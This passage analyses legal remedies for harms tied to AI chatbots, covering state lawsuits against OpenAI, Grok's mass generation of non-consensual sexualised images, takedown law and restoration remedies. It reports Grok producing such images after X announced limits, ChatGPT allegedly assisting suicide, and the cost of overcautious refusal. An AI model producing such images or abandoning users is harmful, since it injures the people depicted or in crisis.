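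In *Borer v. American Airlines* (1977), nine children sought damages for the loss of their injured mother's companionship. The California Supreme Court rejected their claim, saying that money could not give them back her guidance and would simply make them "unusually wealthy men and women" when they grew up. The court treated wrongful death differently because the victim can no longer sue, so the family's lawsuit is the only way to recover anything for the loss of a parent's care.

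Wrongful-death damages do not restore anyone, but they can pay actual bills and prevent a company from owing less for killing someone than for injuring them. Most of the remaining damages are what Goodin calls ends-displacing compensation.

Encarnacion (2021), in *Two Standards of Repair*, argues that damages for lost enjoyment of life are better justified as a way to make victims more resilient than as a way to restore them. A bereaved family might use the money to take a year off work or move house, which could help them go on living even though it would not undo the death. Encarnacion acknowledges that this purpose could make damages unlimited in principle, since almost anyone could be made more resilient, and he proposes reasonableness as one limit.

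### The state lawsuits of October 2026

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Florida had done so in June. Bernard and Hendrix explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that the eight states coordinated their cases and share the same lawyers. The states mainly allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was harmful, especially to children. The alleged harms include encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice, and assisting or failing to discourage suicide and violence.

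The states can win without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death, because their cases rest largely on consumer protection law, which a misleading safety claim can break by itself. This makes their cases easier to win than the Raines', but less useful to a bereaved family. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages. Civil penalties normally go to the state.

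Some of the states also want to restrict development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. That request has little to do with repairing past harm.

OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" (quoted in Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). It released a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that the events the states allege may all have happened before that release, but it also reports that the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

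Idaho wrote that the public had suffered "irreparable harm", including the loss of loved ones. Lawyers use this phrase for harm that money cannot adequately repair, and such harm is a traditional ground for asking a court to order someone to stop causing it. The states have a recent precedent for getting both money and changes to a company's products. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over teenagers' use of social media and promised stronger safety measures on Facebook and Instagram.

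### Sexualised images made with Grok

In late December 2025, X made it easy for users to alter other people's photographs with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Many users asked it to undress women or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly, often as replies to the women.

In January 2026, The New York Times estimated that Grok had posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The same month, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse, used a sample of 20,000 images to estimate a total of about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The second figure is higher partly because it includes men and children and covers two more days.

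Neither figure is a count of victims, because one woman may appear in dozens of images and the Center did not establish how many images showed real people who had not consented. Even if only a tenth of its 3 million did, that would be 300,000 images.

X restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January, then announced on 14 January that it would stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothing. But when Reuters reporters tested Grok soon afterwards, it still produced sexualised images for 45 of their first 55 requests, even though they had told it that the people shown did not consent.

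Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January, California's attorney general opened one on 14 January, and the European Commission opened one under the Digital Services Act on 26 January. The writer Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in New York over images of her. xAI sued her in turn, arguing that its terms of service required her to sue in Texas. In California, other women and several teenagers filed proposed class actions.

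xAI may find it harder than other platforms to rely on Section 230, because although a user typed the request, Grok made the picture.

### Removal within 48 hours

The US Take It Down Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI forgeries. It also requires platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The FTC enforces this duty.

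The duty came too late for most of Grok's victims, because platforms had until 19 May 2026 to comply. It also would not have covered many of the images, because the act defines an intimate image by nudity or sexual conduct. A fabricated picture of a woman in an ordinary bikini generally falls outside that definition, even if she finds it humiliating. The act also does not give victims a right to compensation.

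At the rate the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated, Grok would have made another 545,000 sexualised images in two days, while a platform dealt with one request.

Suppose a user posts a fabricated nude picture of a teacher at 8 a.m. By the time she learns of it at noon, 4,000 people have seen it, among them some of her pupils, and 12 have saved it. She sends a request, and the platform deletes the picture the next morning. The platform has returned to its earlier state, but several effects are outside its control:

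- The pupils remember the picture, and she knows that they do.
- The 12 saved copies are on private devices, and anyone can post one on another site, where she has to make a new request.
- Someone can crop a copy or change its colours so that it no longer counts as identical.
- The ordinary photograph behind the forgery is still on the school's website, and another user can make a new forgery from it.

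Better technology helps with the third problem. Platforms can compare images using a digital fingerprint that still matches after small changes. A free service called StopNCII lets adults create such a fingerprint on their own device and share it with participating platforms without sending the picture. These tools cannot delete private copies or erase memories. Removal mainly limits how many more people see the image, so an hour's delay matters much more just after it is posted than a month later.

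### The remedies that remain

A court that cannot restore the victim can still order several other things, and they do quite different work.

**Money for non-material harm** is a way to acknowledge that the victim suffered something serious. The amount is hard to calculate for a fabricated image, because the victim may lose no income and viewers may know the picture is fake. A fixed minimum avoids this calculation. Since 2022, a federal law has let people claim $150,000 when someone discloses a real intimate image of them without consent. The DEFIANCE Act, which the Senate passed in January 2026, was meant to extend this to forgeries. But such laws mainly target the person who makes or shares the image, who may be anonymous or have no money.

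Care costs are easier to measure. The teacher might need 20 therapy sessions at $150 each, or $3,000. In Goodin's terms, this payment is means-replacing because therapy could help her return to the classroom. Bereaved parents may need therapy at least as much, but California does not compensate them for grief, so they may have to pay for therapy themselves.

**An apology or correction** can repair a false belief. If the teacher's employer thinks the picture is real, a signed statement from the company that made it may save her job. It helps much less with people who knew the picture was fake and looked anyway, and a public correction may lead more people to search for it. An admission of fault can resolve parents' question about whether they should have noticed something. OpenAI's statement that it was saddened does not. California law encourages such caution because an admission of fault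 after an accident can be used as evidence of liability, while an expression of sympathy generally cannot.

**Court orders against repetition** protect people from future harm. In March 2026 an Amsterdam court ordered xAI to stop Grok from undressing people in the Netherlands without their consent, or pay €100,000 a day. Such an order also helps existing victims, since a user could target the same woman again. An order to OpenAI would come too late for Adam Raine, as did the company's rollback of GPT-4o later in the month he died, but it could still matter greatly to his parents. Kristie Carrier, whose daughter Alice also died, asks for safeguards "to protect other users" in Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026).

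**Punitive damages** punish especially bad conduct and are supposed to deter others. In California the Raines can recover them through the survival action if they prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation. This limit works badly when the law awards little compensation for a terrible harm. If a jury valued Adam's own losses before his death at $200,000, the punitive award would probably have to stay below $2 million, which is too little to change the behaviour of a company of OpenAI's size.

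### Spending damages on what the victim cared about

Ben-Shahar and Porat (2018), in *The Restoration Remedy in Private Law*, propose another use for the money. Courts dislike compensating emotional harm because they cannot measure it or tell who is faking. Under the proposal, the wrongdoer would pay to restore the interest whose injury caused the distress, instead of paying the victim.

Ben-Shahar and Porat's main example is Volkswagen, which sold nearly 500,000 "clean diesel" cars in the United States that emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. Some buyers were upset because they had chosen the car to protect the environment. Paying every buyer several thousand dollars would reward those who never cared about pollution and give the others an arbitrary sum. Ben-Shahar and Porat would instead have Volkswagen pay to reduce pollution elsewhere by an equivalent amount.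 The court would then have to measure emissions, which is much easier than measuring each buyer's disappointment.

To identify the buyers who really care, the court or the defendant offers each a choice between restoration and a small amount of cash. In an earlier draft, Ben-Shahar and Porat describe the value of an offer to a victim as:

V = M + aR

Here M is the cash, R is the spending on restoration, and a is how much the victim values each dollar of that spending. It is 1 for someone who cares fully and 0 for a faker. Suppose full restoration costs $100 per person. A third type of victim cares somewhat, valuing the first $50 of restoration at 80 cents on the dollar and the second $50 at 40 cents. The defendant could offer three options:

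| Offer | Value to someone who cares fully | Value to someone who cares somewhat | Value to a faker |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 of restoration | **$100** | $60 | $0 |
| $50 of restoration and $21 in cash | $71 | **$61** | $21 |
| $22 in cash | $22 | $22 | **$22** |

Each type of victim prefers a different offer, shown in bold, so the court can learn from their choices what it could not observe. With one victim of each type, the defendant pays $193. If the victims could choose only between full restoration and $1, the defendant would pay $201, because the victim who cares somewhat would choose full restoration.

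The method works only if victims cannot sell their choice back. Otherwise a faker could choose the $100 project and then offer to cancel it for $80. Ben-Shahar and Porat would therefore ban such deals after judgment.

### Testing the proposal on both cases

Ben-Shahar and Porat consider their remedy suitable for reputational and family values, among others, so it seems promising for the Grok images. The harm might be to a woman's control over how strangers see her body. Suppose 1,000 women win a class action against xAI, and the court lets each choose between $300 in cash and a $3,000 service that spends two years searching for copies and requesting their removal. If 700 choose the service, xAI pays $2.1 million for it and $90,000 in cash to the other 300.

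The court could draw the wrong conclusion about the other 300. In the formula, a low value of a means that restoration does little for someone. For car buyers, that is a good sign that they were not very upset. But a woman whose colleagues have all seen the picture may get almost nothing from having copies removed now. If she values the service at five cents on the dollar, it is worth $150 to her, so she takes the $300. The court would treat her as a faker, although she may be the worst injured of all. Another woman may take the money because she needs it for rent, or because she does not want strangers searching for pictures of her.

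There is also less need here to detect plaintiffs who fake harm, because a forgery of an identifiable woman is itself evidence that someone wronged her. The proposal would work better as an addition to ordinary damages, with xAI paying for a shared service that finds and blocks fabricated images of anyone. The service would help women who never sue, and Ben-Shahar and Porat count such benefits to people outside the lawsuit among the main advantages of their remedy.

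After a death, the proposal has much less to offer. Ben-Shahar and Porat accept that the loss of a loved one cannot be restored, and suggest commemoration or education to prevent similar deaths as indirect relief. The families' requests for safeguards suggest that some would value prevention highly. But prevention would not undo the loss described by a parent quoted by Tech Justice Law (2026), who said that OpenAI is allowed to talk to children and "I can no longer talk to mine."

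The formula fails for such a parent. If no project can make up for any of the loss, a is zero, as it is for someone who lost nothing. A court would learn nothing about the Raines' grief by offering them a choice between a suicide prevention programme and a small cheque. The programme should come on top of wrongful-death damages, and only if the parents want it.

Someone also has to make sure the money buys something new. As part of its settlement, Volkswagen agreed to invest $2 billion in promoting zero-emission vehicles, and it did so largely through Electrify America, a charging company it owns. An AI company could similarly claim credit for safety features it was going to build anyway. An independent body should choose the project, and the company should not own the result.

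### Prevention before the act

If money cannot repair a harm, more effort should go into preventing it. The law already accepts this in places. Ben-Shahar and Porat cite Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed's argument (1972) that an order made in advance can protect what owners personally value about their property better than damages can afterwards. The argument is stronger when a life is at stake. A company that expects to pay damages may treat them as a cost of business. If the law undervalues a death, as California's does by leaving out the life the child would have had, the company will spend too little on safety.

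The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) added that when an action is irreversible and more information is expected, waiting has value because it keeps both options open. Suppose an image tool is asked to put a real person in a swimsuit. Making the picture is worth 10 points if that person agrees and −1,000 if they do not, and 95% of people would agree. Making it without asking is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000, or −40.5 points, and refusing is worth 0. If asking first subtracts one point, it is worth 0.95 × 10 − 1, or 8.5 points, which makes it the best of the three choices.

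One objection to blocking irreversible actions is that nearly everything useful an AI system does is irreversible in some way, since nobody can unsend an email or unhear advice. A system that blocked every such action would be safe but almost useless. The POLAR gate already had this problem with returned goods.

A chatbot's refusal to continue a conversation can also cause irreversible harm. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that is 1.2 million people a week. Suppose a detector recognises 90% of them and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. It would find 1.08 million people at risk and flag about 8 million who are not, including novelists, nurses and people worried about a friend. Ending all those conversations would cut off some people just as they had finally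 disclosed suicidal thoughts, even if only to a chatbot.

The strength of a safeguard should therefore depend on both the harm it might prevent and the useful things it would block. An image tool that refuses to undress real people without their consent loses very little of value, so xAI had no good reason to release Grok's editing feature without that restriction. A chatbot can respond to signs of suicidal intent in ways that do little harm even if it has misread them, such as refusing to discuss methods, encouraging the user to contact someone they trust, and offering to connect them with a crisis line. Calling the police or a parent can save a life, but it can also put the user in danger at home, so a trained person should review the conversation first.
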